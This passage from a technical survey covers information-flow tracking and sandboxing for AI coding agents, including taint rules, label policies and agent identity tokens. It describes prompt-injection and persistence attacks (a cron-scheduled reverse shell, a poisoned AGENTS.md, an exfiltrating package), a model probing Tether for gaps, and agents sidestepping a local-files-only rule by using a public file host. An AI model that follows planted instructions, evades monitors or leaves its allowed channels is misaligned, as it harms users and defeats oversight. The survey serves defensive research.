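1. An attacker asks the agent to set up an hourly job, and AgentLoupe assigns 12 to the request.
2. The agent writes a script that opens a remote command line to the attacker, and adds a line to the crontab that runs the script. Both files now carry 12.
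3. The agent exits.
4. An hour later, cron opens the crontab and takes on 12.
5. Cron starts a shell, which inherits 12 and runs the script.
6. The shell connects to the attacker's address, and the connection carries 12 as well.

A log kept by the agent program would end at step 3. AgentSight's log would too, because cron is not a descendant process of the agent. Some agents have their own scheduler, whose records can help. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the agent OpenClaw, used the agent's history of scheduled runs to count actions that no user message had preceded. But the study still needed a category for actions of indeterminate origin, and an agent's own history would not cover a job it had handed to the operating system.

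Step 4 can also put false labels on unrelated jobs, because cron is a long-running process that starts jobs for everyone on the machine. Under the rules in the table, it would still carry 12 when it starts the next job, which might be a backup that the developer set up years ago. AgentLoupe lets users exclude known sources of noise or make labels expire after a set time. A short expiry time could keep the backup from getting a false label, but it could also remove the true label from a malicious job that runs once a month.

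### A fresh chain for each prompt

The second demonstration involves two sessions of a coding agent. Such agents often read a file called AGENTS.md, which holds standing instructions for a project. In the first session, the agent added to this file an instruction to answer a normal query by running a shell command that prints "hacked". In the second session, the agent loaded the file, received an ordinary request and ran the command.

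When the second session opened AGENTS.md, it took on the first session's identifier. The user's request then started a new chain with its own identifier, and AgentLoupe added a record linking the new chain to the old one. To keep chains separate, AgentLoupe also prevents an older identifier from replacing a newer one and a session from accepting another session's identifiers. It logs each refused transfer as a link.

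Without the fresh start, every session in the project and every file those sessions changed would carry the identifier of the exchange that produced AGENTS.md. Within weeks, much of the project might trace back to that one early exchange, and the identifier would no longer help anyone find what caused a particular command.

The drawback is that the label no longer includes the old influence. Under the join that Denning described, the second session's command would carry both identifiers, but in AgentLoupe it carries only the new one. An investigator can still follow the link, though it shows only that the session opened the file, not that the instruction led to the command. In the demonstration, a language model received both chains and judged that the instruction had led to the command.

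A monitor that must decide before a command runs is in a worse position. Suppose a rule denies network access to any chain that has read a stranger's web page. An agent reads such a page and copies an instruction from it into AGENTS.md. The next session's commands have a new identifier, so the rule doesn't apply to them. The monitor could also follow every link between chains, but then the restriction would spread through the project just as the identifier would have.

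Either identifier is enough to tell that a model was involved, because both stand for model output. A system could therefore combine a permanent *model* label with chain identifiers that start afresh. The label would support restrictions on all model-influenced commands, and the chain identifiers would help investigators find the exchange behind a particular command.

### Agent-Warden's four rules

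Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, do without the model traffic. Someone designates the agent's processes at the start, and every process and file either has a mark or doesn't. Each relevant event updates one mark:

```
mark(target) := mark(target) OR mark(source)
```

A mark can therefore spread but not disappear while the process or file record exists. Four rules determine the source and the target:

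- **Start:** a new process inherits its parent's mark, and keeps it when it switches to another program.
- **Write:** a marked process that successfully writes to a file marks the file. The mark stays when someone renames the file.
- **Read:** a process that successfully reads data from a marked file gets the mark. In AgentLoupe, opening the file is enough.
- **Exit:** when a marked child process ends, its parent gets the mark.

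The exit rule covers short-lived helpers. A program often starts a helper to read a file and receives the contents through a pipe, which carries one program's output to another. Agent-Warden doesn't follow pipes, so without the rule the program would stay unmarked even though it has the data. Cui and colleagues accept that the rule also marks parents that never use their child's output.

They tested the rules on two process trees, with the process numbers in brackets:

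```
agent (1001)
└─ agent_task.sh (1002)    writes intermediate_config.tmp
   └─ mv (1003)            renames it to target_cpuinfo

file_monitor.sh (1005)     independent of the agent
└─ cat (1004)              reads target_cpuinfo
```

The agent starts with the mark. The start rule passes it to the script, and the write rule passes it to the temporary file, which keeps it after being renamed. The read rule then passes it to `cat`. When `cat` ends, the exit rule marks `file_monitor.sh`, a script that the agent neither started nor contacted. The team also recorded the run with Langfuse, which logs what an agent program reports about itself, but that log did not connect the monitoring script to the agent.

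The same rules have an awkward result when the developer builds the project by hand:

```
developer's shell
└─ make                    reads the agent's Makefile
   ├─ compiler
   ├─ rm
   └─ download script
```

The read rule marks `make`, and the start rule marks the three programs below it, as it should. But when `make` ends, the exit rule marks the shell. Every command the developer types there afterwards starts from a marked process. A command that deletes a folder of old photos would look just as model-influenced as the download. When the developer closes the terminal, the mark passes to the program that opened it.

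The exit rule can also mark the wrong process. If a parent process ends before its child, Linux assigns the child a new parent, often systemd, the process that starts the system's services. Cui and colleagues note that the mark may then go to systemd instead of the original parent. Under the start rule, every service that systemd launched afterwards would inherit the mark.

These errors are tolerable in a tool for finding everything an agent might have affected, but a tool for separating human commands from model-influenced ones would have to drop the exit rule and track data through pipes instead. Kashyap and colleagues show that this is possible with Argus, which tracks sensitive data within an agent's process tree and passes labels through pipes and through sockets between programs on the same machine. In the developer's terminal, `make` prints to the screen and the shell reads nothing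 back through a pipe, so the shell would stay *human*. More precise tracking makes less difference inside an agent, because the agent receives its tools' output through a pipe. Once a tool has read something sensitive, Argus labels the agent and every command it starts later in the session.

### How well the trackers work

Agent-Warden, like AgentLoupe, has not been tested in a way that counts its mistakes. Cui and colleagues repeated their scenario 30 times with each of two versions of the tool on two types of processor, and found the expected path every time. This shows that the tool applies its rules consistently, but the team wrote the scenario to produce that path. The longest delay they describe between the agent's work and a later read was tens of seconds, much shorter than a night. Bao and colleagues have two demonstrations, both of attacks they designed, and say they still need experiments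 in which the true chains are known. Across the wider field, *From Agent Traces to Trust* catalogued 26 benchmarks and datasets and found none that evaluates a complete record of influence.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system and shows how researchers could run such a test and why they should expect to find gaps. The system infers from system calls how each shell command moves data between files. To check these inferences, the team generated sequences of file operations whose correct labels they knew, carried out each step by a randomly chosen method, such as a chain of `cat` commands or a copy made inside the kernel, and compared the results. They also had a model try to get around the system. It succeeded in 40% of attempts against the first version and in none against the third, after the team had fixed the gaps it exposed. One gap involved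 hard links, which give the same file a second name. AgentLoupe and Agent-Warden should not have this problem because they attach labels to the underlying file record, not the name, but nobody has searched them for other gaps in the same way.

Sistla and colleagues also found unnecessary labels. A recursive `grep` searches every file under a folder for some text, so it opens and reads them all. Working from system calls alone, Tether has to count every file as seen by the agent, including any secret file that contained no match. Such reads caused 17 of its 74 false alarms. A tracker of model influence would have the same problem. If a developer searches a project that contains one file written by an agent, the search and anything saved from it would carry *model*, even if every match came from human-written files.

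### Where the labels stop

Some gaps are on the machine itself. AgentLoupe can start a chain only if it detects the exchange with the model, which it looks for in two common encryption libraries. Kashyap and colleagues point out that programs written in Go or Rust often contain their own encryption code, without the functions that such tools attach to. Such an agent would need a custom probe. A model that runs on the developer's own computer might not use encryption at all. Agent-Warden avoids this problem because someone names the agent's process in advance, but that person has to know which programs are agents.

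Data can also move without the usual read and write calls, through memory shared between two programs or through `io_uring`, a Linux interface for submitting many operations at once. Agent-Warden doesn't detect either, and Tether blocks both because it can't track them. Browser agents are also hard to track because their clicks and form entries happen inside the browser, and system calls alone don't reveal them.

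Agent-Warden keeps its marks on files in kernel memory, so restarting the computer removes them. The kernel may also discard them earlier if it runs short of space. If the developer had shut down the computer overnight, the Makefile would have no mark in the morning and would count as human-written. AgentLoupe also keeps its labels in kernel memory. Kim and colleagues avoid this loss by storing labels with the file on disk.

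Services shared by many programs are harder to handle. Suppose an agent adds one row to a database and the developer's program later reads a different row. At the kernel level, the database is a server process with a few large files. If the server takes on the *model* label, everything it returns from then on counts as model-influenced, but if it doesn't, the agent's own row comes out unlabelled. Sistla and colleagues leave databases and background processes outside what Tether can trace and let a policy block them instead. Blocking them would affect a lot of ordinary work. Of the recorded agent runs that could be replayed but were excluded from the main test, Tether could stop 36.3% in a system-administration benchmark and 71.5% in a software-engineering benchmark only at such a channel.

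Labels held in the kernel's memory are lost when data moves to another machine, because the network carries the data without them. If the agent's Makefile goes to a shared repository and a colleague downloads it, the colleague's computer has no record that a model wrote it. A file that leaves a machine and later returns can also lose its label. Bühler and colleagues describe a case, disclosed by OpenAI, in which several agents building a spreadsheet together had been told to use only local files. A fault prevented them from opening what the others had saved, so they exchanged the spreadsheet through a public file-hosting site. A tracker could have labelled the upload, but the downloaded copy would have arrived without the label.

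An attack across machines leaves the evidence with different organisations. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, but did not know that the agent belonged to OpenAI. OpenAI had separately noticed unusual activity in one of its own tests. The source became clear only when the two investigations came together.

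Chocron and colleagues propose a way to connect such records without a label. An authorized body, such as a platform's abuse team, places an unusual string in something the agent is about to read, for example a made-up reference number in a support message. It then asks the model provider to search a short window of its logs for that string. A match identifies the session and the customer's account. If the agent's owner might rewrite incoming text to remove such strings, the body can instead use a distinctive combination of topic and tone that the agent needs for its task. The method works only while the agent is still reading new content, and only if a company hosts the model and keeps logs.

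## Restricting a command by what it has read

The trackers described so far mostly record what an agent has affected. To stop an action before it happens, coding agents today mainly rely on two simpler controls. They ask the user before running a command, or run it in a sandbox, which limits commands to fixed lists of files and websites. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, a page of the Claude Code documentation, explains that setting these limits in advance lets the agent work with fewer permission requests.

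Fixed lists can't account for what a program has already read. Fetching a web page is usually harmless, but it leaks data if the address contains text from a private document. A fixed list permits or blocks both requests, depending on whether it includes the website. Anthropic warns that any sandbox with network access can still leak whatever the agent can read. Flowsh, the command shell that Kim and colleagues built, makes the decision depend on labels instead.

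### One label for the whole command

The agent passes Flowsh a command together with its context label. Flowsh then handles the command as follows:

1. It starts the command in a fresh sandbox. The command can use files and a network proxy, but it can't contact other programs on the machine.
2. An eBPF monitor records every file that the command, or any program it starts, opens for reading. Opening a file counts as reading all of it.
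3. The proxy identifies each website the command connects to, though not the individual page.
4. Flowsh keeps one label for the whole command and joins to it the label of each file and website.
5. Before forwarding a request, the proxy compares the label so far with the policy for that destination. If the policy forbids the request, the proxy returns an error and the command continues. The agent can then ask the user to approve that destination for another attempt.
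6. File changes go into a separate layer, which the command can read but other programs can't. When the command ends, Flowsh compares its final label with the policy for every changed file. If any change breaks the policy, the user accepts or rejects all the changes together, because applying only some of them could leave the project inconsistent.
7. Flowsh applies the permitted changes, stores the label with each changed file, and returns the command's output to the agent with the same label.

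For a command *c*, the label is

```
ℓ_sh(c) = ℓ_ctx ⊔ ℓ_arg ⊔ ⨆ ℓ(f) ⊔ ⨆ ℓ(e)
                         f∈F(c)   e∈E(c)
```

where ℓ_ctx is the agent's context label, ℓ_arg covers any labelled variables in the command, F(c) is the set of files the command opened, and E(c) is the set of websites it connected to. If the monitor falls behind, Flowsh pauses the command until it catches up. If it still misses a file, Flowsh assumes that the command may have read anything and gives it the most restrictive label.

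### Working through `curl URL | bash`

Developers often install software with `curl URL | bash`, which downloads a script and runs it immediately. Flowsh's labels for this example have two parts. The first is the integrity label, T or U, and the second is L for public or H for data that only certain people may read. The team's test policy set these limits:

| Destination | Highest label allowed |
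|---|---|
| Ordinary files in the project or temporary folder | (U, H) |
| Protected files, and files anywhere else | (T, H) |
| Any website | (U, L) or (T, H) |

The protected files include Git hooks, which are scripts that the version-control program Git runs automatically. The last row permits a web request if everything the command has read is public, or if everything it has read is trusted.

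Suppose the agent's context is (T, L), and the `curl` and `bash` programs also carry that label.

1. The command starts at (T, L).
2. `curl` requests the script. Any website may receive (T, L), so the proxy forwards the request.
3. The website isn't on a list of trusted sources, so its label is (U, L). Before any data arrives, the command's label becomes (T, L) ⊔ (U, L) = (U, L).
4. `bash` runs the script. Flowsh doesn't need to interpret it, or to track the pipe between the two programs, because they share one label.
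5. The script writes a file in the project folder. The policy permits this, and the file will carry (U, L) from then on.
6. If the script also writes a Git hook, the user has to approve the changes, because hooks require T. If the user refuses, the project file disappears too.
7. If the script opens a private design document, the command's label becomes (U, H). An upload now fails both of the limits for websites, so the proxy stops it.

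In the last case, the project file also ends up as (U, H), even though the script wrote it before opening the document. Flowsh checks files only at the end of a command and does not use the order of reads and writes within it.

Tether, built by Sistla and colleagues, also holds back a command's effects until it has checked them, but it can distinguish the information flows within a command. If one command copies a private file and then a public file, Flowsh labels both copies as private, while Tether labels only the first as private.

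Tether blocked all 344 attacks it could track and stopped 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. For comparison, Sistla and colleagues tested Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model judges each command. It caught 91.6% of the attacks and stopped 9.7% of the harmless runs. When given Tether's policy as text, it stopped fewer harmless runs (3.5%) but also caught fewer attacks (89.2%). Neither version of Auto Mode detected attacks hidden inside scripts. However, the team had refined Tether's policy using runs from the benchmarks, so Tether might stop more harmless work on unfamiliar tasks.

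### How often the user has to approve something

Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 knowledge tasks, such as sorting bug reports or planning a week from chat messages and a calendar. They also built 19 prompt-injection cases from the 11 tasks that involve untrusted data. In 11 cases, the attacker aimed to overwrite a file that would later run as code. In the other eight, the attacker aimed to send private data to a server. The team assumed that the attacker controlled all of the model's output once the injected text had reached it, so that the results would not depend on how easily one model is misled. They also used Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 shell tasks without attacks, and ran every task three times.

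They compared Flowsh with four alternatives:

- **Permissive sandbox:** blocks nothing, so it asks the user before every shell command.
- **Standard sandbox:** combines two Claude Code profiles. It limits writing to the project and temporary folders and network access to common development sites. It also asks before every command, because it could still leak data to a permitted site.
- **Strict sandbox:** blocks all file writes and every website except package repositories, which supply software libraries. It never asks.
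- **Agent-level labels:** tracks labels only in the agent program. It treats all shell output as untrusted and confidential, and asks before every command.

In one setting, a simulated approver refused every call that an attack had influenced and approved everything else. The results for tasks without attacks were:

| | Knowledge tasks completed | Approvals per completed task | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Approvals per completed task |
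|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 64.4% | 10.0 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 1.9% | 0 |
| Agent-level labels | 60.8% | 1.8 | 67.8% | 9.4 |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 |

Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals than the permissive sandbox on the knowledge tasks and 22.5 times fewer on Terminal-Bench. The ratios are this large partly because the permissive sandbox requires approval even for commands that only read files. A product that lets known harmless commands through would need fewer approvals than that sandbox. The Terminal-Bench files also began as trusted and public, so Flowsh had less to stop. Only 29 of the 181 runs it completed there included a request for approval.

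Flowsh's requests were also more likely to concern a real attack. In 39 of the 45 attack runs in which the injected text reached the model, the user's first decision was about the attack. No attack succeeded under any of the defences in this setting, but the approver made no mistakes. The experiment therefore measures how often a user has to decide, not whether people would decide correctly.

Six knowledge runs failed under Flowsh, all because of the agent's own choices. For example, it did not follow a necessary link in an untrusted bug report. On Terminal-Bench, 21 of the 86 failures occurred because Flowsh ends every process when the command that started it ends, so an agent can't leave a web server running and test it with the next command. Another 44 were on tasks that the agent never completed in the permissive sandbox either.

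### When nobody can approve

Agents often work unattended, so the team repeated the tests without an approver. Flowsh and the agent-level labels blocked anything they would have sent for approval, while the sandboxes ran everything their lists permitted.

| | Knowledge tasks completed | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive sandbox | 94.1% | 77.9% | 51 of 51 |
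| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 64.8% | 3 of 39 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 2.2% | 0 of 39 |
| Agent-level labels | 35.3% | 21.3% | 0 of 32 |
| Flowsh | 58.8% | 61.8% | 0 of 40 |

Flowsh completed the most tasks of the three defences that stopped every attack, but its completion rate on knowledge tasks had fallen from 88.2%. All of that loss came from tasks that combine untrusted and confidential data:

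| Data the task needs | Completed with an approver | Completed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted and public | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Trusted and confidential | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Untrusted and public | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Untrusted and confidential | 21 of 27 | 6 of 27 |

This follows from the policy for websites. Public data may go anywhere, and so may confidential data that no untrusted source could have influenced. A command that has read both a stranger's text and a private file meets neither condition. In 18 of the 21 failed runs in the last row, Flowsh had blocked either a web request for this reason or a tool call that needed approval.

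One of the tasks shows why a better model would not solve this. The user asks the agent to find related research and compare it with a private project. In Kim and colleagues' example attack, a downloaded paper tells the agent to install a package called `acme-compare` and run it on the project's design document, which the package then sends to the attacker. But a legitimate attempt at the task also reads strangers' papers and a private document, and may then need to fetch another web page. The command that runs the package and the one that fetches the page both have the label (U, H), and Flowsh can't distinguish the one that serves the user.

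How much this matters depends on the work. More than half of the knowledge runs combined the two types of data because the team designed the tasks that way. A developer on a public project might see almost no loss, while someone whose agent handles both incoming email and internal documents could face it all day.

### Errors that come from the model

Flowsh's threat model treats the language model as trusted, so the test policy guards against outside attackers. An agent that has read only trusted files may send a confidential document to any website. Security researchers call this robust declassification, which means that data may leave only if no attacker could have influenced the decision to send it. The rule does not stop the model from uploading a private document to the wrong site by mistake.

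Kim and colleagues suggest removing (T, H) from the policy for websites. The agent could then send confidential data only to destinations whose owners may read it, regardless of what led it to do so. Harmless work would need more approvals, and the agent would complete fewer tasks when nobody can approve. The team did not measure either effect. In their tests, the tasks that the stricter policy would affect, those with trusted and confidential data, needed no approvals.

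This change would prevent leaks but not damage to files. An agent that has read only trusted data could still overwrite a Git hook by mistake, because T is already the best integrity label and the policy can't require a better one. Tether has a similar gap, although Sistla and colleagues treat the model as untrusted and assume it may issue any command. The agent's context starts at the lowest label, so a file it writes before reading anything sensitive isn't marked as written by a model.

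Flowsh's labels can give the wrong impression about who wrote a file. If an agent in a trusted context creates a Makefile, Flowsh labels it T, but a Makefile that the developer creates in an ordinary editor has no stored label, and the test configuration treats unlabelled files as untrusted.

Flowsh accepts any set of labels with a join and a most restrictive value, so its owner could add *model* and start every agent session with it. Every file the agent wrote and every command in its shell would then carry *model*, so a rule against *model* in that shell would work like a fixed blocklist. The label would be more useful in the developer's own terminal, where only some commands read the agent's files, but Flowsh doesn't monitor that terminal.

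### Rules for the agent's processes

ActPlane, the kernel monitor mentioned earlier, can mark the agent itself as a source, so the monitor's rules apply to whatever the agent does, including its mistakes. To find out which rules developers want, Zheng and colleagues studied the instruction files for agents, such as AGENTS.md, in 64 popular software repositories. A model reads these files but might not follow them.

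The files contained 2,116 separate statements, of which 1,361 (64%) were instructions for the agent to do or not do something. The operating system could check 607 of these instructions. It can check most of those by looking at only one event, such as a command or a file access. The rest depend on earlier events, as in "run the tests before committing", and 81% of the repositories had at least one instruction of this type. Many of the instructions the operating system couldn't check concerned the contents of files, which ActPlane doesn't inspect.

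Written instructions also tend to leave out details that a monitor needs. "Run the tests" doesn't specify which command runs them. Of the instructions that a system could check in some way, including those about file contents, 73.6% depended on facts about the project or the current task. Zheng and colleagues therefore let the agent, which has already read the project, write the rules, and the kernel enforces them. In a test, an agent using GPT-5.5 translated all 607 instructions into rules that compiled, for about three cents each.

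A rule for a project with a Makefile could look like this:

```
source AGENT = exec "claude"

rule build-before-push:
  kill exec "git" "push"
  if AGENT unless after exec "make" exits 0
  since write "src/**"
  because "Build the project before pushing."
```

If a process with the agent's label runs `git push`, ActPlane ends the process unless `make` has succeeded since the last change to the source code. The agent then receives the text after `because`. A rule can also label any process that reads a password file and stop that process from connecting to the network.

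An agent could get around a rule that matches a command by name by pushing the code with a different Git program. The monitor would still detect the network connection, but this rule doesn't cover that connection.

### Why agents may add rules but not weaken them

An agent that writes its own rules could write useless ones, especially after a prompt injection. ActPlane limits the harm by attaching rules to a process and everything it starts, which Zheng and colleagues call a domain. Each domain *D* has its parent's rules plus its own:

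```
policy(D) = policy(parent(D)) + local(D)
```

A trusted program loads the owner's rules before the agent starts. The agent may then add rules for itself and any helper agents it launches, but a checker in the kernel rejects any update that would remove or change an inherited rule. The checker also rejects new labels that would satisfy the `unless` part of an inherited rule, because the agent could use them to switch the rule off indirectly.

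Because rules can only accumulate down the process tree, the worst a hijacked agent can do is add no restrictions of its own. The owner's rules still apply, and other agents' rules don't change. Kashyap and colleagues object that an attacker's text can shape the rules an agent declares while running. Zheng and colleagues accept this, but they rely only on the earlier rules for security and regard the agent's own rules as help for an agent that is trying to comply.

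### How well ActPlane enforces the rules

The team tested ActPlane on 38 rules from 15 of the repositories. For each rule, they recorded two sequences of actions that followed it and three that broke it. Of those three, one broke the rule directly, another put the forbidden action in a script, and the last hid it in a supporting file behind a harmless-looking command. The last case is like an agent changing a Makefile and then running `make`. An agent continued from each recording for up to five steps, and a language model judged whether the defence had led the agent to comply without disturbing legitimate work.

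ActPlane produced the right outcome in 75.8% of the 190 cases. Three systems that check tool calls, including a version of FIDES, did so in 45.3% to 48.9%. These systems did about as well as ActPlane when the agent broke a rule directly, but caught almost nothing when the forbidden action was in a supporting file.

Much of ActPlane's advantage came from explaining its decisions. With a generic error in place of the explanations, the result fell to 53.7%. The kernel still detected 75.4% of the violations, but the agent complied in only 31.4% of those cases, compared with 97.7% when it received the reason. Explanations also raised the number of wrong interventions in legitimate work from 1 to 18 of 76 cases, nearly all because a rule was too broad.

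These results mainly apply to an agent that is willing to follow rules once it understands them. Zheng and colleagues also used 361 tasks with unsafe instructions, such as sending out passwords or wiping a system's settings. Another model wrote rules from each task description before the agent started, so the agent couldn't weaken them. Without ActPlane, the agent carried out the unsafe action in 106 tasks. ActPlane prevented 78 of these, but it also intervened in 16% of the tasks where the agent had behaved safely. Some of the 28 remaining failures happened inside a database or another service, and others consisted only of harmful text.

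ActPlane also offers no clear way to make exceptions. Kim and colleagues point out that the papers on ActPlane and Tether don't describe how a user could approve a blocked action, although their own results show how much work can depend on such approval.

### A contract for each task

*ContractWarden* replaces the rule language with three choices. Before a task begins, a model proposes how the agent may use each file or folder on a list, and a person confirms or changes every choice. `allow` adds no restriction, `deny` blocks access, and `no_egress` allows reading but then cuts the agent off from the network. The agent's process can't start until the kernel has the complete contract.

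The `no_egress` mark spreads through processes, files and pipes, and a task can't remove it. If one process reads a private file and writes a summary, any process that reads the summary loses network access too. The mark doesn't pass from a child process to its parent when the child ends, as marks in Agent-Warden do. The monitor checks every attempt to send data, not only new connections, because an agent could otherwise connect to a server, read a private file, and then send it over the open connection.

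The team wrote 19 tests, covering points such as open connections and renamed files, and ContractWarden passed each of them in all 30 runs. ActPlane, run once on each test, fully passed 9. The comparison favours ContractWarden, because the team derived the tests from its own security goals and left out ActPlane's rules about the order of events. It still revealed one relevant gap, which is that the tested version of ActPlane checked new connections but not data sent over existing ones.

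ContractWarden depends on the person choosing correctly. It doesn't protect files missing from the list, and someone has to confirm a contract for every task. Kashyap and colleagues count this as a disadvantage and prefer to derive the policy from the user's request. `no_egress` also can't be lifted during a task, so an agent that reads a private file early has to finish without the network, even if its next request would have revealed nothing.

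## The view that separate identities and sandboxes can replace tracking

The systems described so far track data that an agent has read or written. A simpler approach is to give the agent its own account, its own credentials for other services, and a sandbox that contains only what its task needs. Ordinary logs then show whether the agent or the person acted, without any data tracking. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends that agents have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of whoever operates them.

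Separate identities avoid several problems that trackers have. Accounts survive a restart, while AgentLoupe and Agent-Warden lose their labels. A process doesn't change accounts when it reads one of the agent's files, so reading one can't cause the developer's terminal to be marked as the agent's, which can happen under Agent-Warden's exit rule. Credentials also work between machines, whereas a label in one computer's kernel doesn't travel with data sent over the network.

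### On one machine

On Linux, every process runs under a user ID, and the programs it starts normally inherit that ID. The kernel compares the ID with the permissions of each file the process tries to open. Suppose the developer creates an account called `agent` that may write to the project folder but may not read the developer's private keys. If the agent runs `make`, the compiler, the deletion and the download that `make` starts all run as `agent`. The log correctly attributes them to `agent`, and none of them can read the keys. A container narrows the agent's access further by giving its processes their own view of the files and the network.

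Microsoft has built a version of this into Windows. Its *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes a preview, off by default, in which an agent has its own standard account and works in a contained environment. According to Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025), Windows attributes everything the agent does there to the agent's identity. Agents in this workspace use programs much as people do, so the log can cover actions such as clicks, which are hard to reconstruct from system calls.

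### Across services

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an online service without sharing a password. The program receives a token, a digital pass that it presents with its requests. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, distinguish two ways for a program to act for someone else. Under impersonation, the token identifies only the user, so the service can't tell the program from the user. Under delegation, the program keeps a separate identity, and the token can name both. If a coding agent asks a package repository to publish a new version of the developer's software, the relevant part of its token might be:

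```
{
  "sub": "developer@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "coding-agent@example.com" }
}
```

The first line names the subject, whose authority the agent is using. The `act` claim names the actor, the party making the request. The repository can log both names and deny the agent actions that it would let the developer take directly.

If the agent passes the job to a build service, which then contacts the repository, the agent moves down a level:

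```
{
  "sub": "developer@example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "build-service@example.com",
    "act": { "sub": "coding-agent@example.com" }
  }
}
```

The token preserves the history, but the standard forbids the repository to use it when deciding on access. The repository may consider only the developer and the build service, and the agent's name is "informational only". A rule against agents publishing packages would therefore not stop this request. Under information flow control, the join would keep the agent's mark on the request no matter how many programs had handled it.

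### Work on standards

The details of agent identity are still under discussion. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each agent exactly one identifier, backed by short-lived credentials that the language model can't access. Its tokens name the user in `sub` and the agent in `client_id`. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, has adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version.

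McGuinness objects to inferring the agent from `client_id`, because that field identifies a registered program and several agents may share one registration (*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, 2026). McGuinness would instead name the agent and its type, such as `ai_agent`, in `act`. An organisation could also write its own rules about earlier actors in the chain, although the issuer of the latest token may not have verified those actors. Each organisation would decide which agents may act for which users.

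NIST has not yet settled on guidance. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlined a project to show how companies could apply existing standards to agents, including ways for access systems to distinguish agents from people. The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), and the demonstration project was still being planned in November. It would initially cover agents inside organisations but not those from untrusted sources. Consumer services have a harder problem, because a customer may give an agent their password. FIDO, another standards body, is working on credentials that would tie an agent to its user, but NIST says this work is in its early phases.

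### Agents that share the user's account

Many desktop agents have no separate identity. Security Risk Advisors' *The AI Attribution Problem Nobody in Security Is Talking About* (2026) describes agents such as Claude Cowork and OpenClaw that act under the user's account, in the user's session, and often through the user's own programs. If an agent opens Word and edits a document, the log records that the user ran Word. NIST warns that this arrangement lets the agent impersonate the user and gives it broad access.

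An agent with its own account can still end up using the user's. NIST points out that an agent may find forgotten credentials on a machine or ask the user for a password during a task. Once it logs in with either, the service records its actions as the user's.

Security Risk Advisors, a consultancy, suggests estimating the agent's involvement from records that companies' security software already keeps. An action scores 90 to 100 if the agent's own process carried it out, and 50 to 79 if another program, such as Word, changed a file shortly after the agent handled it in the same session. The consultancy acknowledges that the score is only a probability, and it doesn't report how often the scores are wrong. Like AgentSight's time window, this method would miss a build that the developer starts the next morning.

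When an agent and its user share an account, disputes over who took an action are hard to settle. Security Risk Advisors gives the hypothetical example of a user who says the AI must have deleted a database. An investigator couldn't confirm or refute this from the shared account's log. With separate accounts, the investigator could at least establish which account deleted the database. But if it was the agent's, the log still wouldn't show whether the user had asked for the deletion, the model had misunderstood a request, or a web page had influenced the model.

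A record of what the user approved would partly address this problem. Kasselman and colleagues propose that the server that issues the tokens must obtain the approval, for example through a notification on the user's phone, so the evidence doesn't depend on the agent's log. Clicking "allow" in the agent's own window would not be enough to authorize an action. The record would help most when the request describes the action precisely, since someone who approved "run the build" may not have known that the build deletes a folder.

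### When the developer runs the agent's file

Separate accounts also fail in the Makefile example, even if the agent never touches the developer's account. The agent writes the Makefile as `agent`. The next morning, the developer types `make`, and the whole build runs under the developer's account. If it contacts another service, it uses the developer's credentials, with no `act` claim for the agent. Assuming that the agent uses delegated tokens when it has its own account, the logs would show the following:

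| What happens | Account in the local log | Names in the token | Model-influenced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent runs `make` under its own account | agent | developer and agent | yes |
| A desktop agent runs `make` in the developer's session | developer | developer | yes |
| The developer runs `make` with the agent's Makefile | developer | developer | yes |
| The developer runs `make` with a handwritten Makefile | developer | developer | no |

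The last three rows look the same. The file system records an owner for each file, which may offer a clue. If the agent created the Makefile, the owner is `agent`, but if it edited one that the developer had created, the owner is usually still the developer. Either way, the build runs under the same account, because reading a file doesn't change a process's account. Accounts follow Agent-Warden's start rule but have no equivalent of its read rule.

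The sandbox fails at the same point. The `agent` account can't read the developer's private keys, but a script that the agent wrote can read them once the developer runs it. Such handovers are routine because coding agents produce files for people to use. In the Windows preview, the agent can access folders such as Documents, Downloads and Desktop, according to *Microsoft Explains How It Will Secure AI Agents in Windows 11*. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI Agent feature* (2025) reports that the agent can read and write to the user's folders, so its files appear where the user normally works.

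In a stricter arrangement, the agent would work on a copy of the project inside a container, and its changes would reach the developer's copy only after the developer approved them. The developer could then catch a harmful script before running it with full permissions. Once approved, though, the Makefile would look like any other file in the project, and an ordinary account log would not connect next month's download to the agent. Preserving that connection would require a mark on the file and a rule for passing the mark on, which a tracker provides.

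### Permission to act and influence on the act

Least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions its task requires, limits what an agent can do regardless of what has influenced it. It is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary apps because an agent's task keeps changing. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a browser agent asked to comment on issue 745 in a software project. The agent needs permission only to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, those permissions no longer match the task. The system could clear the agent's context and work out new permissions from the request alone, but the agent would lose its earlier work. If the system kept the context, text written by strangers could influence which permissions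 the agent received.

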